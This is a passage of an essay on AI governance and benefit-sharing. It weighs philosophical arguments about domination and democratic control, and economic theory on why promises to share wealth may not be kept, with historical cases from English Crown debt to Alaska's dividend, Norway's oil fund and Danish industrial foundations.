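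Builders could reply that a reward is worth little without control, because whoever took over might run the company badly. This is a reason to protect the reward, for example with a fixed payment, but it doesn't show that builders have earned authority over other people. The economic case for builder control doesn't show that either. In Hart and Moore's example, the chef should own the yacht because ownership will lead her to learn the cuisine, and the argument doesn't depend on whether she deserves to be in charge.

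Many contributors to AI companies already accept money without control. Anthropic's new investors paid billions of dollars for shares that gave them almost no influence. It would be odd for the company to insist that contribution must earn control after denying it to people who contributed so much. The public is in a worse position, because investors could read the terms and decide not to buy.

### Does equality require more than money?

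The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can be unfree even when nobody mistreats them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. If your employer could fire you for talking about politics but lets you say what you like at election time, you are still speaking only with the employer's permission.

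Another of Pettit's examples is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. In *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, an imaginary conversation based on Pettit's books, Mantzavinos (2021) explains that Nora's husband adores her and denies her almost nothing. But 19th-century law lets him control her life, so her freedom depends on his continued kindness.

An AI dividend could put people in Nora's position. Suppose most jobs have disappeared and a company's voluntary fund pays a family $40,000 a year. They live well, but if the directors can stop the payments whenever they like, the family has a strong reason not to criticise the company. Doubling the payment would make the family richer, but it would also give them more to lose by speaking out.

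Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking freely, moving house, making contracts or getting the resources one needs. He says it can arise between corporations and consumers, but a company doesn't threaten anyone's basic liberties just by raising the price of a chatbot. Few people would fear losing a dividend of $1.40 a year, either.

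Pettit's remedy is a legal right to the resources people need, including when new technology has made their skills worthless. He would therefore care less about whether the family had a vote at the AI company than about whether the company could cut off their income.

Arneson doubts that unused power is so bad. He imagines a troll under a bridge who could stop people from crossing, but everyone knows he never will. The troll dominates them by Pettit's definition. But Pettit also says that free people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and people crossing this bridge have no reason to fear the troll.

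This is a good objection if the troll will never change. Nobody can be that sure of an AI company, because it can get new leaders and investors. OpenAI's profit cap, for example, lasted only six years.

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, objects more to being ranked below someone than to power itself. In Pettit's account of his view, only a person can be your superior, not a company or a state. But the people who make an organisation's decisions could still be your superiors. At Anthropic, for example, any four of the seven founders can decide most stockholder votes.

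Kolodny thinks unequal power matters less when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. By that standard, the ordinary power of AI companies over their customers isn't very troubling, because a customer who dislikes Claude can use another model. But nobody can opt out of a catastrophe caused by an AI model. Kolodny's remedy for political power that people can't escape includes giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence how officials use it, which an AI dividend would not do.

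The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also cares mainly about how people stand in relation to each other. In Arneson's summary, she thinks everyone must be able to take part in a democratic society as a full member. According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), she treats the distribution of resources as secondary. A dividend might help someone too poor to take part in public life, but it would help that person just as much if their rich neighbours didn't get one.

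John Rawls, probably the most influential political philosopher of the 20th century, criticised a system very like the compromise. His late book *Justice as Fairness*, which O'Neill discusses in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, rejects what Rawls calls welfare-state capitalism. Under that system, payments to the poor may be generous, but "control of the economy and much of political life rests in few hands".

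O'Neill imagines a society in which a small elite makes every decision about investment and production. A government could tax the elite and pay out the money until everyone had the same income, but the elite would still decide what society produced and what jobs there were. O'Neill adds that people who live on these payments may come to see themselves as passive recipients and lose self-respect.

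Rawls preferred a "property-owning democracy", which would keep private ownership but spread productive capital widely, tax large inheritances and limit the influence of money on politics. Altman's 2021 plan to give every adult shares in large companies is a little like this, though it would probably have left founders in charge.

O'Neill finds Rawls's argument about power convincing but is less sure about some of his other arguments. For example, he thinks inheritance taxes and excellent public schools might be enough for equal opportunity, even if a few people owned most of the capital. Narveson (2017), in *'Property-Owning Democracy'? 'Liberal Socialism'?*, thinks that Rawls's requirements are unclear and that, once clarified, they favour a capitalist welfare state.

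Rawls was writing about a whole economy, and no small group of AI companies runs one yet. His objection will become much more serious if AI does most of the world's work, which is also when a dividend could be large enough to live on.

### Who decides what the benefits are?

The most serious problem with the compromise is that control and benefits aren't really separate. Directors can reduce what the public receives by spending more on research, and they decide whether the company works on medicines or advertising.

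Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a version of this problem inside an AI system itself. Suppose the system chooses whatever outcome gives the highest value of

(1/|D|) × Σ f(u_d),

where D is the set of people whose values count, |D| is their number, and u_d is how good the outcome is by person d's values. The function f gives extra weight to improvements for those who are least satisfied.

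For example, let f be the square root, and suppose one person's satisfaction is 1 and another's is 9. Raising the first person's satisfaction by 3 adds 1 to the sum, while raising the second's by 3 adds only about 0.46, so the system will help the person who is worse off. But if the second person owns the system and leaves the first out of D, helping the first adds nothing to the sum.

Whoever controls such a system can choose D and f. Today's AI models don't contain a formula like this, but their developers still decide whom to serve and whose complaints to take seriously.

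Builders don't have complete freedom. If they and the public own the same kind of shares, both gain when profits rise, and customers influence what a company makes through what they buy. Neither of these does much for people who can't afford the product, or who never use it but could suffer if something goes wrong.

Some decisions affect everyone and would divide people even if the builders were completely unselfish. Suppose a company has a model that could cure many diseases. If it releases the model now, there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A year of safety work would reduce that to 1%. Ana is 70 and has an illness that the model would cure. Without the model, the illness has a 20% chance of killing her within the year. Ben is 20 and healthy, with a 0.1% chance of dying in that time.

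| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of surviving | 97% | 79% |
| Ben's chance of surviving | 97% | 99% |

Ana should want the company to release the model now, and Ben should want it to wait. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that how soon people want AI depends on their values, and that those who care a lot about their own or their family's survival may want it to arrive in time to save them.

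An equal dividend doesn't help the company choose between Ana and Ben, since both would get the same amount whenever it released the model. If it released the model now, it could offer Ben money for the extra 2 percentage points of risk, but it would have to do the same for billions of other people, some of whom would refuse any amount. If it waited, it could compensate Ana, but she might die before she could spend the money. There can be only one release date, so somebody has to decide whose interests come first.

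Bostrom and colleagues think that shared benefits are part of what builders owe people for putting them at risk. They describe a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would share in the danger from a superintelligent system, and so in fairness should get some of the gains.

This is a good argument for a worldwide dividend, and against one that pays only Americans. But paying people for a risk isn't the same as having their permission to impose it. The payment may also be far too small, since most people would want much more than $1.40 a year to accept even a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

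Asking for permission could also become harder. Bostrom and colleagues worry that an AI system might become persuasive enough to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if that person had their own capable AI adviser.

They also wonder whether political participation would still improve decisions if AI could predict everyone's preferences. Participation might not be needed to find out what people want. But if Ana and Ben wanted different things, somebody would still have to decide how the AI system should choose between them.

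### Could the law make these decisions instead?

Defenders of the compromise can reply that companies don't have to make these decisions alone. A government could set the maximum risk, ban certain uses and make companies pay for harm, while leaving them to run the business. Drug regulation already works roughly this way, with companies choosing which drugs to develop and a regulator deciding whether each one is safe enough to sell.

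If a legislature set the maximum risk at 2%, the company would have to wait. Ana would lose, but in a fair democracy she would have had as much opportunity as Ben to influence the rule. Pettit thinks laws can protect people from domination just by restraining the powerful, much as antibodies protect people who don't know they have them. The laws don't have to cover everything, since social pressure alone can prevent minor abuses.

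I think this is the best reply to the objection, but it changes the compromise. Builders would still run their companies, while the public would control some of the most important decisions about AI. Anyone who defends the compromise this way accepts that people are owed a say in those decisions as well as money.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar questions on what basis AI labs should consider themselves "democratically authorised" to pursue such a disruptive technology. He thinks democracies should ask whether they want anyone to build a powerful AI system at all, as well as whether it meets high standards once built.

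*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) summarises Lazar's more general view that we should judge power by whether the right person holds it, and whether they use it in the right way and for the right ends. A magistrate can set someone's bail, but a passer-by can't, even if he would choose a sensible amount. An AI company that gave all its profits to the poor would be using its power for a good end, but it might still have no more right to that power than the passer-by has to set bail.

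Relying on the law has its own problems. The girl in Azerbaijan can't vote for the US Congress, whose laws may determine how much risk American companies impose on her. An international treaty could give her government a voice, but Bostrom and colleagues note that treaties usually take years or decades, and superintelligent AI could transform the world much faster. They want governments to be able to act quickly or to slow AI down until they can catch up.

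A majority can also treat a minority badly. Arneson imagines the permanent Protestant majority in mid-20th-century Northern Ireland passing laws to subordinate Catholics while leaving them free to vote and speak. Voters could similarly choose cheap AI services whose harms fall mostly on a minority. Besides an equal vote, people would need legal rights that a majority couldn't easily remove.

### What each kind of scheme provides

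The table separates the equal claim into a claim to benefits and a claim to a say. It assumes that each scheme works as intended.

| Scheme | Builders' contribution claim | Equal claim to benefits | Equal claim to a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable fund that owns shares, such as Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Builders keep control and most of the stock | Partly met, since managers choose whom to help | Unmet |
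| Trustees who elect directors, such as Anthropic's LTBT | Builders keep their stock but share control | Unmet, as the trust pays nothing | Unmet, though trustees limit the builders' power |
| Windfall Clause | Builders keep control and most of the profits | Met only if profits are enormous and everyone gets the same | Unmet |
| Public wealth fund without votes | Builders keep control and most of the stock | Met for citizens if it pays them equally | Unmet |
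| Public wealth fund with half the votes, as in Sanders's bill | Builders lose half of their control and stock | Partly met for Americans, since Congress could spend the money on services | Partly met for Americans, through elected officials |
| Safety laws alongside any of these | Builders still run the ordinary business | Depends on the other scheme | Partly met for voters in the country that passes the laws |

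The OpenAI Foundation could do more than Anthropic's Fund to restrain the builders because it also appoints directors, but neither gives the public a say.

Independent trustees are more valuable on Pettit's view than on Kolodny's. If the trustees can stop a company's leaders from acting as they please, people depend less on those leaders' goodwill. But people who want an equal say would have no more influence than before, and the trustees would now have power over them too.

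Sanders's fund would give Americans some influence over AI companies, but only indirectly. A voter who cared about a single release decision would have very little chance of affecting it, as with most government decisions. The more unusual problem is that the American government would gain power over systems that affect the whole world, while people elsewhere would get neither a vote nor a dividend.

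## Why might those in control stop sharing?

People who have no say in an AI company have to rely on whoever controls it to keep paying them. Even if the controllers are sincere when they promise to share, keeping the promise may not suit them in ten years, when the company is far richer and already has whatever it hoped to gain by promising. This is the commitment problem: people have reason to doubt a promise from the start if whoever makes it will later be free and tempted to break it.

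Doubt that those in control will keep a promise to share can hurt both sides. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained in its account of that year's economics prize that bad economic institutions often survive because nobody believes the ruling elite's promise to reform them.

### Plans that stop being the best plan

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government with good intentions can have this problem. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. Suppose houses there would be worth $20 million to their owners, a levee would cost $100 million, and floods would do $150 million of damage without one. The government's best plan is to announce that it will never build a levee, so that people stay away. But once the houses are there, building the levee costs less than the flood damage would. People can work this out,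 so they build, the government builds the levee, and the country ends up $80 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

The government's later decision affects what people do now, because they act on what they expect. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period, π₂ what the government does in the second, and S the welfare of society. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so a government that simply does what is best at the time ignores

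(dx₁/dπ₂) × (dS/dx₁),

the effect of its decision on people's earlier behaviour times the value of that effect. Doing what is best at each moment is the best plan overall only if this term is zero.

Patents are closer to the case of AI. A government promises an inventor years of monopoly profits so that she will work on a new drug. Once the drug exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it. With AI, the company promises the public a share of future profits, and in return it may get lower taxes, idealistic staff or a town's permission to build a data centre. Once it has these, the payments are only a cost, unless it will need the same favours again.

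Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need rules even if they aren't "stupid or evil". A company's directors in 2036 might sincerely believe that safety research would do more good than that year's payment to the public, and they might be right. But if they're free to make that choice every year, the public can't count on the money.

The same theory explains why powerful people sometimes limit their own future choices. Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority of workers might want a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists would then save more and wages would rise. Similarly, AI investors may put in less money if they expect governments to tax profits heavily once they arrive, so a binding agreement that limited what the public could take could help builders too.

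### How the English Crown became a safer borrower

A ruler can make promises believable by keeping them for a long time or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking them. According to *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), England's early Stuart kings did neither. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and made his lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8%, and did not repay the principal until 1628.

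A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this incentive isn't enough on its own. It tends to fail in wartime, because a king who may lose his throne cares less about future loans. It can also fail when he finds another source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late 13th century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

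After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest, gained the right to audit spending, and stopped the king from dismissing judges at will. Parliament represented wealthy people, including many of the kind who lent to the Crown, so lenders now had a way to block a default. Kings had reason to accept the new rules because their opponents had already dethroned two kings and Parliament gave William III enough tax revenue to fight France.

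Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about half that by the end of the decade and 3% by the 1730s.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, are more doubtful about the effect of Britain's new rules. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and moved in step with Dutch rates. Britain's rates were also no lower than those of European countries with weaker protection for property. The government did borrow far more than before, so the new rules may still have helped, but lenders seem to have taken about a generation to trust them. An AI company that binds itself may also have to wait a long time for the public's trust.

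### Why elites gave people the vote

In the 19th century, several European elites extended the vote to poorer people, who could then tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did this to prevent revolution, and that offering money alone would not have worked. An elite may pay generously while unrest threatens it, but it has no reason to continue once the threat has passed. The poor know this, so they want a lasting concession, such as the vote.

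For example, suppose the elite could give the poor $10 billion a year, and the poor value each year's money at 90% of the previous year's. If the poor had the vote, they could take that sum every year, which would be worth $100 billion to them. If the elite pays only in years of serious unrest, and each later year has a 10% chance of unrest, its promise is worth $19 billion. The poor would then prefer a revolution that gained them $50 billion to the promise, but they would prefer the vote to either.

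If the chance of unrest is 80% instead, the promise is worth $82 billion and the elite can keep its power. A well-organised working class may therefore get money without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the model's main proposition. The general reasoning is therefore more reliable than any exact threshold.

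Britain extended the vote through major reform acts in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and this did eventually bring material benefits. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War must explain part of the increase. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Britain did not introduce health and unemployment insurance until 1906–14.

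Historians and economists disagree about how much fear of revolution contributed to Britain's 1832 reform. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister at the time, as wanting reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change of the electoral system, not an uprising. But Osborne also mentions riots after the House of Lords rejected the reform in 1831, so there was unrest whatever Grey meant. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines how members of Parliament voted in March 1831. It finds that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest mattered, and that violent unrest had some influence in towns but not in the countryside.

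In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) looked at every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that rulers may have deliberately shared power in up to about a third of them. Most of the others followed rulers' mistakes. This suggests that AI companies' leaders are unlikely to give up control just to make their promises believable, though it doesn't make promises without votes any more believable.

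### When is it worth paying?

Someone who cares only about money will keep paying an amount s each year only if

s ≤ q × P,

where P is the loss that others can impose for stopping and q is the chance that they do.

Suppose a company pays the public $4 billion a year, about 4% of what Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund was worth in early December. If skipping a year's payment has a 10% chance of causing lawsuits and lost sales that cost $20 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion, which is less than the payment, so the company will skip the payment. It will pay if the chance is at least 20%, or if the possible loss is at least $40 billion.

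More generous promises need more protection. Giving every US resident $1,000 a year would cost $343 billion annually. Payers who risked losing $500 billion by skipping a year would still pay only if the chance of that loss was at least 69%.

The gain and the loss have to be compared over the same period. A company that stops sharing for good saves $4 billion every year, so it would recover the cost of a single $20 billion fine after five years.

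Controllers may also care about the recipients. If they value making the payment at g, they will pay as long as s is no more than q × P + g. A large g can make up for weak enforcement, but outsiders can't measure it and it may change when the company gets new leaders.

### When the votes and the money differ

Suppose a company's founders, its investors and the public each receive a third of its $90 billion annual profit. The founders have 50.1% of the votes, the investors 30% and the public 19.9%. If a simple majority can change the split, the founders can vote themselves all $90 billion. They may leave the others something to keep them cooperative, but the founders decide how much.

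An entrenched rule would make the split harder to change, but a supermajority doesn't always protect the public.

| Votes needed to change the split | Who can change it | Can the public lose its $30 billion against its will? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | The founders alone | Yes |
| Two-thirds | The founders with either other group | Yes |
| 75% | The founders with the investors | Yes |
| 85% | All three groups together | No |

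Under a two-thirds rule, the founders can play the other groups against each other. They could threaten to join with the public and leave the investors with nothing. The investors might then accept $20 billion if the founders took the public's share rather than theirs. The public, which could also lose everything, might offer to accept $10 billion. The founders could end up with nearly all the profit.

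The 85% rule works because the founders and investors together hold only 80.1% of the votes, so they can't reach 85% on their own. If the company issued new stock that reduced the public to 10% of the votes, the other shareholders could reach 85% without the public. A better rule would require a group's consent before anyone could reduce its share, however few votes the group has.

Either rule must also apply to its own repeal. If a simple majority can repeal the 85% rule, the founders can repeal it and change the split the next day. Protecting the one-third share also doesn't guarantee $30 billion, since the founders could still spend most of the profit on research.

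Founders couldn't take other shareholders' dividends this openly, because those shareholders could sue for breach of the duty of loyalty. The example applies to people who have a promise but no shares, and to a public wealth fund whose rules a legislature can change by majority vote.

### If companies and states need people less

Ordinary people can impose losses on companies and governments partly because their work is useful. They can strike, for example, and a government that ruins them loses tax revenue. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that these losses, P, will fall if AI replaces most human work. Companies and states would then resemble governments that live on oil revenue and have little reason to invest in their citizens. Jan Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions will serve people less well as they come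 to depend less on people. In the same way, Edward I could rob his old lenders more easily once he had new ones. If P fell from $50 billion to $10 billion while q stayed at 10%, the largest payment worth making would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. One reply is that people without jobs can still vote, and Drago and Laine themselves count voting as a reason the powerful care about people. Another is that P could rise, because richer AI companies would have more for a government to tax. Both replies assume that governments will still answer to voters when most of their revenue comes from a few companies.

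### Why the payments might continue

A very rich giver may hardly notice the cost of sharing. Paying everyone in the world $1,000 a year would take only about 0.13% of world output if the economy were 50 times its present size. Bostrom and colleagues argue that even slight generosity could then be enough. But a completely selfish trillionaire won't give anything away unless someone can make him. The argument also works better for a fixed sum than for a percentage, since 5% of a company's profit is the same fraction however large the profit becomes. And a company in a close race with a rival may consider even small sums important if the money could buy more computing power.

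A company that often raises money also has a reputation to protect. If a broken promise had lowered Anthropic's stock price by 5% when it raised $119.5 billion in November, the company would have raised about $6 billion less, a loss larger than the $4 billion annual payment in the earlier example. But investors might welcome a broken promise to the public because they would keep the money, whereas the Crown's lenders wanted it to keep its promises because it owed the money to them. A company's reputation will therefore protect the public best if the company needs the public's goodwill, or if its staff would leave over a broken promise. A company fighting to survive may still break its promises, as a king might in wartime.

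When companies compete, customers and staff can leave for a rival that treats the public better, provided it is about as good. Competition also makes it harder for one company to become powerful enough to ignore the government. But it can put generous companies at a disadvantage, because a company that gives away 5% of its profits has less to invest than a rival that gives nothing. A law requiring every company to pay would remove that disadvantage, at least within the countries that enforce it.

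Governments can impose much larger losses than customers can. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion cancels a 5% public stake, which makes its other owners $100 billion richer. If there is a one-in-five chance that the legislature responds by taxing away a quarter of the company's value, the owners' expected loss is also $100 billion. If the chance is any higher, canceling the stake would leave them worse off on average.

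This protection depends on courts that the company can't intimidate and on voters who can remove a government. Drago and Laine doubt that voters will achieve much. They cite a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come only from total war, violent revolution, the collapse of states and pandemics. Acemoglu and Robinson's figures for Britain give more reason for hope. The Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901 without any of these. But the data are poor, and British workers at the time could still threaten to strike.

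Some of those in control also want to share. Anthropic's founders pledged most of their stock although no law required them to. Acemoglu and Robinson, who usually emphasise fear, think British women won the vote mainly because social values changed. They add that women's suffrage had no major effect on redistribution from rich to poor, which suggests that good values have more influence when those in power give up little by acting on them.

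Relying on leaders' good values also means relying on those leaders, or others like them, to stay in charge. Founders die or retire, and a company's next leaders may not feel bound by a pledge their predecessors made. A founder who wants the payments to continue therefore has a good reason to make them hard to stop.

### What would make a promise easier to believe

The theory suggests five features that should help keep controllers sharing. The first removes the need for yearly payments, and the others mostly make controllers more likely to suffer if they stop.

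| Feature | How it should help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assets transferred early | Controllers would have to take property back, which is harder than not paying | The assets may lose value, or a government may seize them |
| Automatic formulas | Everyone can see when a payment is too small | Controllers can lower the profit that the formula uses |
| Enforcers with standing to sue | Someone can take a broken promise to court | The enforcer may lack money or accept a weak settlement |
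| Amendment by outsiders only | Controllers can't rewrite the promise themselves | The outsiders may be too friendly to the company |
| Votes for recipients | Recipients can resist decisions that reduce their payments | They may have too few votes to change anything |

Transferring assets early probably helps most, because those in control then don't have to decide every year whether to pay. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland to farmers in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared communist revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the two countries stayed relatively equal afterwards but did not become democracies until much later.

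A company can transfer shares in a way that makes them easy to take back. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, for example, holds its shares through a company that Anthropic owns, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns its shares outright.

Kydland and Prescott favour simple rules because people can easily tell when a government has broken one. They also suggest that new economic rules should take effect only after two years. An AI company could accept a similar delay before cutting its payments to the public. The delay would give recipients time to sue or to elect a government that would help them. The leaders who proposed the cut might also have left before they could benefit from it.

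Outsiders with power over the payments could be tempted to misuse it. After 1688, Parliament could have started robbing lenders as the king had. North and Weingast think one reason it didn't is that nobody could act alone. The Crown had to propose any spending, Parliament had to approve it, and independent courts protected private rights. Similarly, an outside body could have the power to block a cut in the public's payments but not to decide where the money goes.

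Strict rules also make mistakes harder to fix. A company might have to pay out cash during a crisis even if everyone, including the recipients, would prefer it to wait. The agreement could allow a delay if both the company and the recipients' representatives consented, and require the company to pay interest on the delayed payment.

No agreement can list every way to reduce a payment, so recipients also need some influence over decisions that nobody foresaw. If recipients elected a few directors, those directors could object when the company spent its profits on a project that mainly benefited the founders. Builders who want to keep control may refuse this, but they could still give recipients a vote only on changes to the payments.

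## When have promises to share wealth been kept?

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth every year since 1982, and OpenAI's executives have reportedly used its fund as a model for sharing AI's gains. For the past decade, however, the state has paid much less than the amount set by its own formula. Some other institutions have kept similar promises more fully, and others have barely kept them.

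### Alaska's shrinking dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties would go into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest this principal but can't spend it without another constitutional amendment, a protection that doesn't cover the fund's earnings.

By law, the state calculates 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years, sets aside half of that for dividends, and divides the money equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, 21% of its five-year income of $20 billion would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, $2.1 billion, would give each of 600,000 recipients $3,500.

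In 2016 Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, in line with the formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and the legislature did not override him. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The drafters of Alaska's constitution had considered it "a fiscal evil" to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because later legislatures and governors could not then decide how to spend it. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for money coming out. The legislature therefore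 has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto any part of it.

The formula is still law, but politicians now choose the amount. Newsday reported in 2025 that lawmakers widely consider the formula unaffordable, and that since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. The table shows how much each recipient got. The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The amounts for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include extra payments for energy costs.

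| Year | Payment | Year | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2020 | $992 | 2026 | $1,200 |

Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 dividend was also $1,000, plus $200 for energy. The dividend formula would have produced about $3,650, Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. Paying that amount would have cost the state $2.4 billion, compared with $674 million for a $1,000 dividend. Governor Mike Dunleavy wanted to pay the full amount, but the state House passed the smaller dividend 21 to 19, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska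 House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

The fund itself is in good shape. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) values it at $91.9 billion and reports that this transfer made up about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted revenue. A $1,000 dividend takes less than a fifth of a transfer that size. Much of the rest pays for schools and other public services, so Alaskans still benefit, though not through equal cash payments.

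Most of the people who receive Alaska's dividend can vote, but lawmakers still stopped following the formula that set its size. Those voters also want good schools, and the state has no personal income tax to pay for them. Voters may have done more to preserve the dividend than to protect its size, since no legislature has abolished it. Senator Sanders's AI fund would face the same pressure because its payments would also need yearly approval.

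### Norway's restraint

Norway saves its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global and transfers some of the fund's money to the national budget each year, rather than paying citizens a dividend. Since 2001 a spending rule has tied these transfers to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government estimated that return at 4% of the fund's value until 2017, when it lowered the estimate to 3%, according to *The budgetary rule*. The IMF says the rule is meant to be fair to later generations while letting the government spend more in a bad year.

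The rule is a political guideline that parliament could drop with an ordinary majority, but governments have mostly spent less than it allows. They rarely used more than 3% of the fund even when the limit was 4%, according to The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016). The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts spending at 2.6% in 2025 and 2.7% in 2026.

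Norway's government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026), or $63.6 billion by Al Bayan's (2026) conversion. A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The oil fund was worth nearly 23 trillion kroner in October, or about 4 million kroner per inhabitant, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*. The planned spending is therefore about 2.7% of the fund, or roughly $11,000 per inhabitant. Spending 3% would have added about 74 billion kroner.

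This restraint has been easier because the fund has grown from $895 billion in 2016 to around $2.4 trillion now, so politicians can spend far more without breaking the rule. If the fund lost 40% of its value, 3% of the remainder would be about 414 billion kroner, roughly 200 billion less than the government plans to spend from the fund in 2027. According to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, the fund was expected to cover 26.8% of budget spending that year. A permanent 40% loss would force Norway to find savings or new taxes worth nearly a tenth of its budget, or to break the rule.

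Norwegian politicians have still done something unusual by mostly keeping a promise to people who couldn't punish them for breaking it. Today's voters would have gained from larger transfers from the oil fund, while the people who benefit most from restraint are too young to vote or not yet born. One reason the promise has held may be that the money pays for services nearly everyone uses, so no party can win votes by taking one group's dividend to pay for another group's schools. Norway also had a well-run government and high taxes before it found oil, so its politicians were less tempted to rely on the fund.

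### Danish foundations that own companies

Some Danish founders have given controlling stakes in their companies to foundations, which have no owners. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still controls Carlsberg. Founders can't take back the shares they give. The foundation's board usually has to keep the company going as well as give money to good causes, and it needs the consent of Danish authorities to change the foundation's basic purposes.

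The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest Danish equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation. It has about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. In 2024 it awarded around 10 billion kroner (about $1.5 billion) in grants, much of it for science and health. These grants were roughly 1% of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend about half that percentage of its own assets.

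The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also shown that it will use its votes. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. The Foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to the company's board than the board had proposed. The chair and six other directors left, and the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board as well. OpenAI's nonprofit lost a similar confrontation in 2023, when employees threatened to leave with the ousted chief executive. The Foundation faced no such threat from Novo Nordisk's scientists. It was also trying to make the company more successful, so the episode doesn't show that it would accept a large loss for the public's sake.

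Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these companies for decades. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), he and his colleagues find that these companies borrow less, change their managers less often and survive longer than others. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

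Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than others, though economists might expect them to perform badly because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if profits rise. With the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, Thomsen later found that such companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. This is a reason, besides safety, for OpenAI to reduce the overlap between its two boards.

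The survival figures probably exaggerate the benefits of foundation ownership. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already established. A brewery given to a foundation at age 30 has survived the years in which most businesses fail, so comparing it with every new business is unfair. Comparing companies of the same age and size would help, but a founder who chooses a foundation may be unusually cautious about debt, and that caution could explain why the company survives. The evidence on share prices comes from a small number of listed companies in one country.

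A few very large foundations provide most of the grants. How much the Novo Nordisk Foundation gives depends on the success of insulin and weight-loss drugs as well as on its legal form. Some smaller foundations put most of their effort into preserving their companies.

### How California made Blue Cross pay

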